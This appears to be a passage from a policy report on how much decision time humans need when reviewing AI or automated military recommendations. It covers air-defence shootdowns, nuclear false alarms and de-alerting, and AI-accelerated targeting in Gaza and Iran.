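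Committing to an answer first can also make people rely too little on the machine's advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered alone, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. When they had less time to revise, people usually relied on the AI less. They may have kept their first answers because they had no time to reconsider. Keeping a first answer would protect an operator from bad advice, but it would also mean ignoring good advice, such as a warning that a supposed enemy is a friend.

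Experience with AI also seems to affect how people judge its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with help from a human or an AI adviser in some versions of the task. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The experiment compared advisers rather than time limits, so it cannot measure the effect of extra time, but it suggests that a pause could affect crews differently depending on their experience with AI.

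Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, goes further and argues that having a person oversee a machine creates a false sense of security. Sometimes the person makes things worse. US Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. But a launch is a well-understood physical problem that the same computer solves repeatedly, unlike identifying a disguised truck.

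### The control-room curves

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long treated human error as a function of time. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the probability that a control-room crew has not diagnosed an abnormal event by a given time. Engineers call the plot of this probability against time a time-reliability curve.

| Time since the alarm | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
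|---|---|
| 1 minute | Almost certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| About a day | 1 in 100,000 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, the chance of failure is roughly 10^(−t/10), where *t* is the time in minutes, so each extra ten minutes cuts it tenfold. No laboratory experiment on AI advice has found an improvement close to that size.

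These figures rest largely on expert judgement, because serious plant emergencies are too rare for anyone to have observed whether 1 crew in 10,000 fails to diagnose the problem within an hour. By the handbook's own account, its estimate of 1 in 100 at 20 minutes could be ten times too high or too low.

The curve cannot be used to set a time for approving a strike. A plant crew has to work out what is wrong from hundreds of instruments, while a targeting operator often only has to accept or reject one suggestion. But the crew starts without a suggested answer, and the experiments show how much a wrong suggestion can impair judgement.

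The curve also doesn't account for cases where the whole crew shares a mistaken belief. At Three Mile Island, the crew's wrong diagnosis lasted about two hours, until the newcomer arrived. The later handbook's figures give a crew less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of still being wrong after that long. One accident can't disprove the curve, but this one suggests that extra time helps much less when nothing prompts the crew to question their first diagnosis.

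### Three aircraft

In March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both people aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew had little access to the wider air picture, which might have shown that the jet was friendly.

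Accounts differ on how long the crew had. ARI, citing a 2017 report on the Patriot by John Hawley, gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact. The British board of inquiry said the crew had about a minute to decide. It also found that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

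According to the inquiry, more time would probably have saved the aircraft even if the crew had thought no harder, because the label would have been corrected as the jet moved. But the crew already had a minute, so a five-second minimum would have made no difference.

The Army responded by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. Soon afterwards, a tactical director ordered launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them. According to ARI, the change triggered an automatic engagement, and the director either did not know that it would or forgot. This second accident destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Army had not added any time after the step for someone to make a decision.

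Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 on 8 January 2020, minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation. A Guards commander said the air-defence operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved the unit without realigning its radar, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees and the departing plane appeared to be flying in from elsewhere. The operator tried to report the target to his superiors, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the approval he needed.

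More time would have let the operator call again, but it would not have corrected the radar. He fired a second missile less than a minute after the first, relying on the same false picture. A link to civilian air traffic control, or a check of the radar against a known landmark, would have helped more than another ten seconds. Canadian investigators later criticised Iran for providing little evidence for its account, so even these details are uncertain.

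Having several minutes to decide did not prevent the US cruiser *Vincennes* from shooting down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf at the time, and the shootdown killed 290 people. By the US military's reckoning, the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible air threat. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. A sailor checked the schedule of commercial flights but missed this one, which had left late.

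The ship's displays already showed the information that could have prevented the attack. The captain of a nearby US frigate, the *Sides*, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. If the *Vincennes* crew had waited several more minutes, they might have seen the airliner pass harmlessly overhead, but if it had been a fighter, they could have lost the ship. A person whose only job was to read the altitude aloud from the display could have done so in a few seconds.

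Direct observation can mislead in the same way. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gunners both reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Another minute with the same reports might only have made him more certain. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions, but thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources could have changed the outcome.

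Even on the shortest estimates, the crews that shot down the Tornado, PS752 and Flight 655 may all have had five seconds. Two of the three might not have had to wait under Viteznik's proposal, because it exempts defences against incoming munitions. The Patriot crew believed they were firing at an anti-radiation missile, and the Iranian operator believed he was firing at a cruise missile. If the exemption depends on how the system or its crew has labelled the target, mistaking an aircraft for a missile would remove the pause as well as cause the attack. Congress could avoid this by limiting the exemption to weapons that can hit only small projectiles at short range, but long-range systems such as the Patriot would then need separate rules.

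## What have nuclear forces learned from making weapons slower to use?

A government can decide how long its own nuclear weapons take to launch, whereas an air-defence crew cannot slow down the aircraft coming towards it. Since the Cold War, nuclear states have added people, technical steps and time to the launch process. They have also planned to drop some of these controls in a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

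### Coded locks, second officers and stored warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. The crew guarding the weapon cannot use it until someone elsewhere releases the code. The lock therefore adds a technical step and requires another person's consent, but it adds hardly any time once the code arrives. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that nuclear states could cooperate on AI safety as they once did on these locks.

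Code locks on nuclear weapons prevent unauthorized use only as long as senior commanders keep the codes to themselves. In 1986 the political scientist Michael Wallace told *Peace Magazine* that plans for Europe called for unlocking weapons early in a crisis, after which every tactical commander from Hamburg to the Swiss border could have used them. Some weapons may also lack locks that outsiders assume they have. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) cites a CIA warning that some Russian submarine crews might be able to launch without codes from the General Staff.

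A two-person rule requires two people to act together. In a US missile launch centre, two officers authenticate the order and take their keys from separate lock-boxes, according to the defence news site Warrior Maven. This makes it hard for one confused or disloyal officer to launch a missile. But both officers receive the same order and check only that it is genuine, not whether the country is under attack, so the rule would not stop a launch that the president ordered because of a false alarm.

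If a force stores its warheads apart from its missiles, a launch needs transport crews, lifting equipment and a great deal of time. The United States and the Soviet Union both separated weapons this way after the failed Soviet coup of August 1991. President George H. W. Bush took US bombers off alert, and air force crews unloaded and stored the bombers' nuclear weapons. Both countries then moved thousands of short-range warheads into central depots.

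Removing warheads is a drastic form of de-alerting, and there are milder ones. Maintenance crews can pin open the switch that lets a missile's engines ignite, so that someone has to enter the silo and remove the pin before a launch. Submarines can patrol with flood plates still fitted to their launch tubes. The table uses Blair and colleagues' 1997 estimates for the three physical changes.

| Control | People it adds | Technical step it adds | Time needed to undo it |
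|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Whoever releases the code | Coded lock | Almost none once the code arrives |
| Two-person rule | A second officer | Separate keys | Almost none |
| Pinned ignition switch | Maintenance crew | Pin inside the silo | A visit to every silo |
| Submarine on modified alert | None beyond its crew | Flood plates and other preparations | About 18 hours |
| Separate storage | Transport and loading crews | Warhead absent from the missile | Weeks |

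Some measures add almost no delay. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries, a friendly gesture that did not reduce the danger of an accidental launch. Missile commanders could reload the target coordinates within seconds, and a Russian missile launched by accident without a target would have automatically switched back to its wartime target.

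### How thirty minutes become three

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. It is meant to save missiles in silos, which cannot move. It gives nuclear leaders a decision window like the air-defence crew's, but with far more at stake.

A land-based Russian missile would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation. The disarmament campaign Global Zero (2020) estimates that a US satellite would detect it after about one minute. Warning crews would then have three or four minutes to judge whether the alarm is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). A 1975 RAND report released by the National Security Archive (2019) estimated that US Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes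 after the president decided to launch.

Subtracting these figures from the flight time shows roughly how much time is left. The right-hand column uses Blair and colleagues' flight time of 15 minutes for a missile fired from a nearby submarine.

| | Land-based missile | Nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Detection | −1 | −1 |
| Judging whether the alarm is genuine | −4 | −4 |
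| Launching and climbing clear | −7 | −7 |
| Left for everything else | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |

The steps before a US president can decide how to respond to a nuclear attack include reporting up the chain of command, finding the president, connecting advisers and explaining the options. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who estimate that the president would then have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's timeline leaves two or three minutes at best. Russian leaders had even less time overall in 1997, because Western submarines patrolled about 2,000 miles from Moscow. Russian procedures had to fit the whole process of detection, decision and transmission of orders into less than 15 minutes.

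A president can always choose not to launch. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study ordered by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) stress that the United States has long had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. Its submarines at sea could retaliate later. The short time to decide is therefore partly a choice, but only for a country whose leaders trust that enough of their forces would survive an attack.

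### Four false alarms

In November 1979, someone loaded a training scenario into the live computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks, and the screens showed a massive Soviet strike. Officers contacted the warning sites, whose radars and satellites had detected no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false missiles on US displays. The number of missiles displayed kept changing in no sensible pattern, and the sensors had again detected none.

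Stanislav Petrov had less information in September 1983, when he was the duty officer and a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming US missiles. Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. He reported a malfunction, and later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with so few missiles. He was right, but the same reasoning might not have worked if the system had falsely reported 200 missiles.

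In January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was a scientific probe sent to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. When the rocket's stages separated, it looked like several missiles, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The crews kept tracking it, and after about eight minutes senior officers concluded that it was heading out to sea. Only a few minutes remained before the deadline for a response.

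The American officers needed a few minutes to check data that had not passed through the faulty computer. The Russian officers needed enough time to see where the rocket was going, much as the British Tornado's flight path would probably have shown that the Patriot had mislabeled it. In both nuclear alarms the evidence was available within minutes, so even a short delay was useful. The 1995 alarm is a good reason to doubt Wallace's 1986 argument that it hardly mattered whether people had one minute, five or ten, because they would follow standard procedures anyway.

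US procedures now formally require this sort of independent evidence. Chambers and colleagues describe a rule that two sources using different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, must confirm an attack. Participants in a conference then compare the warning with other information, including the state of international relations.

But the rule may be relaxed when tension rises. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”*, write that during a US–Russian crisis, one sensor system could be enough for a high-confidence assessment, and that commanders would also treat the loss of a sensor to presumed enemy action as a sign of attack.

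Suppose each of two independent sensors has a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving a false signal in a given hour. Both will do so in the same hour about once in a million hours. If a signal from either sensor is enough, instead of both being required, a false assessment becomes about 2,000 times as likely. Commanders have a reason to accept one signal, since an enemy might destroy the other sensor before attacking. But doing so removes the second check when leaders are most ready to believe an alarm.

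None of the four alarms arrived during a direct military confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis. Chambers and colleagues are reassured that people recognized every past false missile warning as false before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. That is a real success, but if one of those warnings had started a war, no one could have kept adding to the record.

### What an extra minute is worth

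*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that, if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack about half the time. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) modelled the US missile-warning system after six false alarms between 1978 and 1980.

Such models often treat alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive at random around a steady average rate. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, combine this with fault trees, which trace how individual failures lead to a larger one. A much simpler version shows why decision time matters. The chance that at least one false alarm remains unresolved at the deadline is

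P = 1 − exp(−n × e^(−W/m))

where *n* is the expected number of serious false alarms during the crisis, *W* is the time available to check each one, and *m* is the average time needed to resolve it. The formula assumes that an alarm has the same chance of being cleared up in each remaining minute.

With one expected alarm and an average of three minutes to resolve it, the results are:

| Time available | Chance of an unresolved false alarm |
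|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 31% |
| 10 minutes | 3.5% |
| 15 minutes | 0.7% |

Two expected alarms and a three-minute window give 52%, which is close to Wallace and colleagues' result but doesn't confirm it, because the inputs here are invented. In his interview, Wallace put the rate of extremely serious false alarms at about one a year. At that rate, a 30-day crisis would have an 8% chance of containing one. A figure near 50% would require a longer crisis, or alarms that people would dismiss in peacetime but take seriously in a crisis.

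The simple formula also treats each alarm as separate, so it could underestimate the risk. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how one side might raise its readiness while checking a false alarm. The other side detects this and raises its own readiness, which then seems to confirm the alarm. However, an unresolved alarm need not lead to a launch. Chambers and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that the United States would launch a massive strike when there was no threat. Small yearly risks still accumulate. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, considers a 1% yearly chance of wrongly concluding that an attack is under way, which would come to about 26% over 30 years.

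### The argument over de-alerting

Blair and colleagues wanted to make launch on warning physically impossible. Under their plan, the United States would disable its land-based Minuteman missiles and keep its submarines at least 24 hours from being ready to fire. Russia would take similar steps. Leaders who received an alarm would then have to wait to see whether any warheads landed.

The plan was also meant to hinder anyone who seized control of the weapons. During the 1991 coup, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff held the power to launch Soviet nuclear weapons for three days. Codes offer little protection against the people who control them, but even those people would need time to put warheads back on missiles.

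Many US officials have opposed de-alerting because a crisis could start a race to make the missiles ready again. Suppose both sides have taken the warheads off their missiles, and one starts putting them back as a precaution. Satellites show the other side trucks arriving at the silos, but its leaders cannot tell whether this is caution or preparation for an attack. Whichever side finishes first could destroy the other's missiles before they can be launched. This race would last hours or weeks, compared with the several minutes leaders have to decide when missiles are on alert. A US government review concluded in 2010 that lower alert rates would give an enemy a reason to attack before US missiles were ready again.

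Chambers and colleagues add that the ability to launch quickly helps to deter an attack on the silos, because the attacker cannot be sure the missiles will still be there. They also point out that a rushed president can make the opposite mistake and fail to act in time to prevent further nuclear strikes. They recommend keeping the ability to launch quickly and gaining decision time in other ways, such as rehearsing with advisers, improving early warning and making communications harder to destroy.

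Blair and colleagues addressed the danger of a race by keeping enough weapons out of an enemy's reach. Under their plan, six US submarines carrying up to 576 warheads would have remained undetectable at sea. An enemy would have had to attack about 500 silos to destroy the land-based missiles first, and would have gained little by doing so. Chambers and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They describe US forces as highly survivable and say that survivable forces reduce the pressure to launch quickly. The two groups disagree about whether prompt launch still deters enough attacks to justify the risk of a mistaken launch.

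For the United States, the vulnerability objection looks fairly weak as long as its submarines stay hidden. It was stronger for Russia in 1997, when only two of its 26 missile submarines were typically on patrol. US bombers were still off alert in 2019, nearly three decades after Bush's order, which is some evidence against the fear of a race. That evidence is limited because the United States kept missiles ready on land and at sea.

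Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI could weaken this reassurance. He writes that if AI-enhanced sensors could reliably locate submarines, states would be less confident that they could retaliate, and so would have more reason to strike first.

Some measures are easier to verify than others. Satellite images can show warheads leaving silos and how many submarines are in port. Blair and colleagues also proposed electronic seals to show that nobody had replaced a missing part. They admitted that neither country could determine the readiness of the other's submarines at sea without elaborate arrangements. Their plan also relied on treaty inspections, but the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

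Science for Peace argues that abandoning launch on warning as a policy needs no verification. A country that decides to wait reduces its own risk of a mistaken launch whatever its rival does. But its rival has no proof of the change, and a frightened leader could reverse the policy in a moment, whereas a physical safeguard, such as a pin in a missile silo, is harder to ignore.

### Keeping a human in the loop, but where?

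In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he would not call this an agreement, but that getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting was a success. Chris McGuire, another former official, recalled that when he suggested such a commitment only three years earlier, in 2021, Pentagon staff found it strange because they could not see why anyone would let AI decide.

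The statement covers the decision itself. The United States, Britain and France made a broader promise in 2022 that covers actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that states have not specified which actions those are. They might include judging whether a satellite signal is a missile, estimating the size of an attack, drawing up the president's options or transmitting the order. The commander of Russia's missile forces has said that replacing a human in the decision is "currently impractical", which does not rule out doing so later.

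These gaps matter because software could do nearly everything before the decision and still leave a human in the loop. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a hypothetical automated chain that starts with sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader makes the decision, but all of the leader's information comes from the machine. The drone operator faces the same problem with the farmer's truck, on a much smaller scale.

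The Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, has proposed more specific limits. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, its executive director, Kimball (2026), calls on governments to keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from the systems that authorise a launch, and to bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, whether in advance or during a war. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) also proposes regular reports and independent audits. Other proposals are narrower, such as a bill introduced in Congress in 2023 to deny funds for launching nuclear weapons with autonomous systems.

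The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) describes such a "firebreak", in which a person would have to carry results from the warning system to the separate system that authorises nuclear use. A software fault could then produce a false alarm but could not by itself turn it into a launch order. This barrier is useful against runaway software but much less so against false information, which the person could carry across in good faith.

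It also would not catch errors that enter from outside. Shanahan points out that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems can influence nuclear decisions without leaders realising it. He wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems. Kimball reports that by March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces was describing AI as integral to his command's mission, including for analysing large streams of data.

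### Would faster warning give leaders more time?

Vaddi thinks AI could help by detecting an attack sooner and analysing it faster. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green likewise argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation, used properly, could give leaders more time in a crisis. Kimball, however, expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for judgement. Shanahan accepts that better warning could be stabilising, but thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

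The time budget shows how both effects are possible. If software cuts the four minutes that warning crews spend assessing an alarm to one, the president has six minutes to decide instead of three. But those four minutes are also when people look for mistakes. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an AI that integrated all the sensor data in 1979 would almost certainly have judged the training scenario to be a real attack, because the scenario was designed to look like one. The president would have had twice as long to decide, but based on a confident report of an attack that did not exist.

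Earlier warning can also mean more false warnings. The Nautilus Institute (2026), a security research group, reports that US missile-warning doctrine for regional forces accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert those forces. In the simple model above, software that doubled the number of false alarms would reduce the risk only if it also gained more than about two minutes, because 3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.1. A smaller gain would leave the risk higher than before.

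AI might work better as an additional check than as a replacement for the people in the warning centre. In 1995, a program that searched recent launch notices could perhaps have matched the rocket to Norway's message within seconds, but the radar crews would still have had to track the rocket long enough to see its course. New weapons may also offset some of the time that software saves. Chambers and colleagues warn that advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons could shorten warning times.

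### Why a state might want less control

Locks and delays are designed for governments that want to be able to stop a launch. A government making threats may want its rivals to believe that it cannot. If Russia threatened a nuclear strike on a NATO country, the country might doubt that Russian leaders would invite retaliation by carrying it out. The threat would be more believable if a machine were programmed to launch and the leaders could not stop it.

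Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested this idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that humans controlled the launch, while others read that a computer would launch the weapons automatically if it detected NATO forces intervening.

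Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It made MPs 9 points more willing to back down, although they did not find the automated threat more believable on average. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain about what a machine would do. The effects were modest. The survey also told people that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies of that and might be bluffing.

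A state might also automate for defence. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. If the system detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leaders, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer, who still had to act but no longer needed approval from above. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept risky automation more readily when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. Protecting that ability may therefore do more to keep people in control than another promise to keep them in control.

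### What a warhead store cannot teach about software

De-alerting works best on large objects that are hard to move. Missiles whose warheads are stored in a depot cannot carry out a nuclear strike, however urgent the order. Putting the warheads back takes weeks, and satellites can detect this. Locking away AI software does not provide the same guarantee, because someone can copy it first.

An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch systems is much harder to inspect than a limit on missile silos, because satellites can count silos but cannot show what a computer is doing. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that even inspectors on site would need to see the code running, and that a determined state could disguise the code's purpose. Neither country in such an agreement could be confident that the other had complied.

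An army could still apply the lesson to the equipment that software needs to act. It could store an attack drone's warhead separately, or require someone to install a physical arming key before each mission. Without the warhead or key, the drone could not attack, no matter what happened to copies of its software. But these controls would not restrict a decision-support system, which needs only a screen to display its advice and a person willing to trust it.

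## What happens to human review when AI produces targets faster?

When software only recommends targets, a person still approves each strike, so an army can speed up the software without changing its rule on human approval. But faster recommendations leave less time for each approval. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That averages about one target every 86 seconds.

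The number of people who must be reviewing at any moment is the rate at which targets arrive multiplied by the time each one takes:

reviewers = targets per hour × hours per review

Reviewing 1,000 targets at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours. Finishing in a day would take about 14 people working continuously, or about 42 working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in under six hours, and the log would contain the same 1,000 human approvals.

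Reviewers don't have to do all this on the day of the strikes. Planners pick fixed targets such as bases well before a war, and three people working eight-hour days could review all 1,000 targets in two weeks, spending 20 minutes on each. The 86-second figure therefore shows how little time there would be for each target if review waited until the bombing began, not how long anyone looked at a target in Iran.

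### Where the software saves time

The main US targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data feeds and sits between the raw intelligence and the later reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A simplified version of the process looks like this:

| Stage | What people do | Reported time saving |
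|---|---|---|
| Data fusion | Bring together images, intercepts and reports | One system replaces eight or nine |
| Nomination | List and rank proposed targets | Hours cut to minutes |
| Vetting (optional) | Check the intelligence behind each target | None |
| Legal review | Check that the attack would be lawful | None |
| Approval | Decide whether to strike | None |
| Strike | Launch the weapon | Faster threat warnings to aircrew |

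AI saves time mostly at the start of the targeting process. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). If target lists arrive faster and nothing else changes, a backlog builds up for the lawyers and commanders who review them. The military can add reviewers, let targets wait, or shorten each review. Shortening reviews requires no new staff and delays no strikes, so it can happen without anyone deciding on it.

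Faster software could also make review more careful. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command (Centcom) from 2016 to 2019, said in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026) that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. Software that processes all of it might reveal a reason not to strike that people would otherwise miss.

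Suppose a force keeps 35 people on duty around the clock, and each target takes 30 minutes to prepare and 20 to review. They can handle about 1,000 targets a day. If software cuts preparation to one minute, commanders can choose either to have the same people spend 49 minutes reviewing each target or to keep reviews at 20 minutes and handle 2,400 targets a day.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries use AI systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, which leaves operators very little time to review the intelligence.

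AI also saves time on tasks other than approving strikes. The head of US Air Force special operations credited AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Faster warnings make crews safer without reducing anyone's chance to stop a bad attack.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known claims about very short reviews concern the war in Gaza. In 2023 and 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with unnamed Israeli military sources about the software Israel used to find targets after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) bases much of its argument on these reports.

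One source said automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Reviewing 100 targets would take about 33 hours of work a day at 20 minutes each, or about 33 minutes at 20 seconds each.

Another source described spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the target was male. The magazines also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militants, or none. Checking the target's sex would stop an attack on a woman marked by mistake, but not on a man marked by mistake, even if the check took twice as long.

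The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people who could be attacked, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of their own work, so it cannot be treated as an average for the whole force.

The sources also described why reviewers hurried. One compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced scarcity of time. In a nuclear alarm, the missile's flight time limits how long leaders have to decide, whereas in Gaza, if the sources are right, commanders set the limit themselves by expecting people to keep up with the software.

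Reviewers may also have a personal reason to agree with the machine. Amoroso and colleagues point out that operators will take the blame if they wrongly override it, but can blame the machine if they accept a bad recommendation. Longer reviews would leave that incentive in place.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that a 10% error rate made attacks on unlawful targets virtually certain, and that Israel therefore broke the laws of war. That conclusion depends on what happened after Lavender marked someone. If reviewers removed most of the errors, far fewer than 10% of strikes would have hit the wrong person, but almost all the errors would have remained if they checked only the target's sex.

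### Maven and the school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children, though counts differ. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base and separate entrances by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's website.

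The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Centcom, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike, and concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

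Most of what has emerged about the cause comes from unnamed officials. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But nobody had linked that tool to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts then reviewed the building several more times without correcting the database.

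Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the old record went into Maven and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. They said some Centcom staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence, though it is unclear why. According to CNN's sources, cited in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons' Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn*, senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about old intelligence on Iranian targets for "expediency".

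In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and others gave a different emphasis, saying that people compiled the target list over many years and missed what an internet search could have shown. Both accounts can be right. People made the original mistake, and other people may then have trusted the software to catch it. That would be harmful reliance even if the software worked as intended.

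Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven also uses Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran, and said a human makes the final decision. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions." These statements are all consistent with the officials' account, in which people approved an attack based on a record that people had failed to update.

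### Would a longer final review have saved the school?

Extra time would probably not have helped if reviewers had spent it on the same record. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Without a recent photograph to compare with the old one, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military. A lawyer and a commander who both rely on the same database entry are likely to miss the same mistake, however long they have.

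The missing information was quick to find. A reviewer told to search for the site by name might have found the school in five minutes, while one with only the target file might have missed it even with a whole day. A late check can work well when it brings in new information. A congressional human-rights commission opened its hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026 with the example of Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader in Iraq in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison saw panic on one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding. The crew launching a long-range missile at Minab could not make this kind of visual check, because they could not see the school's painted walls.

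At the same hearing, the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She argued that the person approving often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. The evidence so far suggests that information was the main thing missing at Minab.

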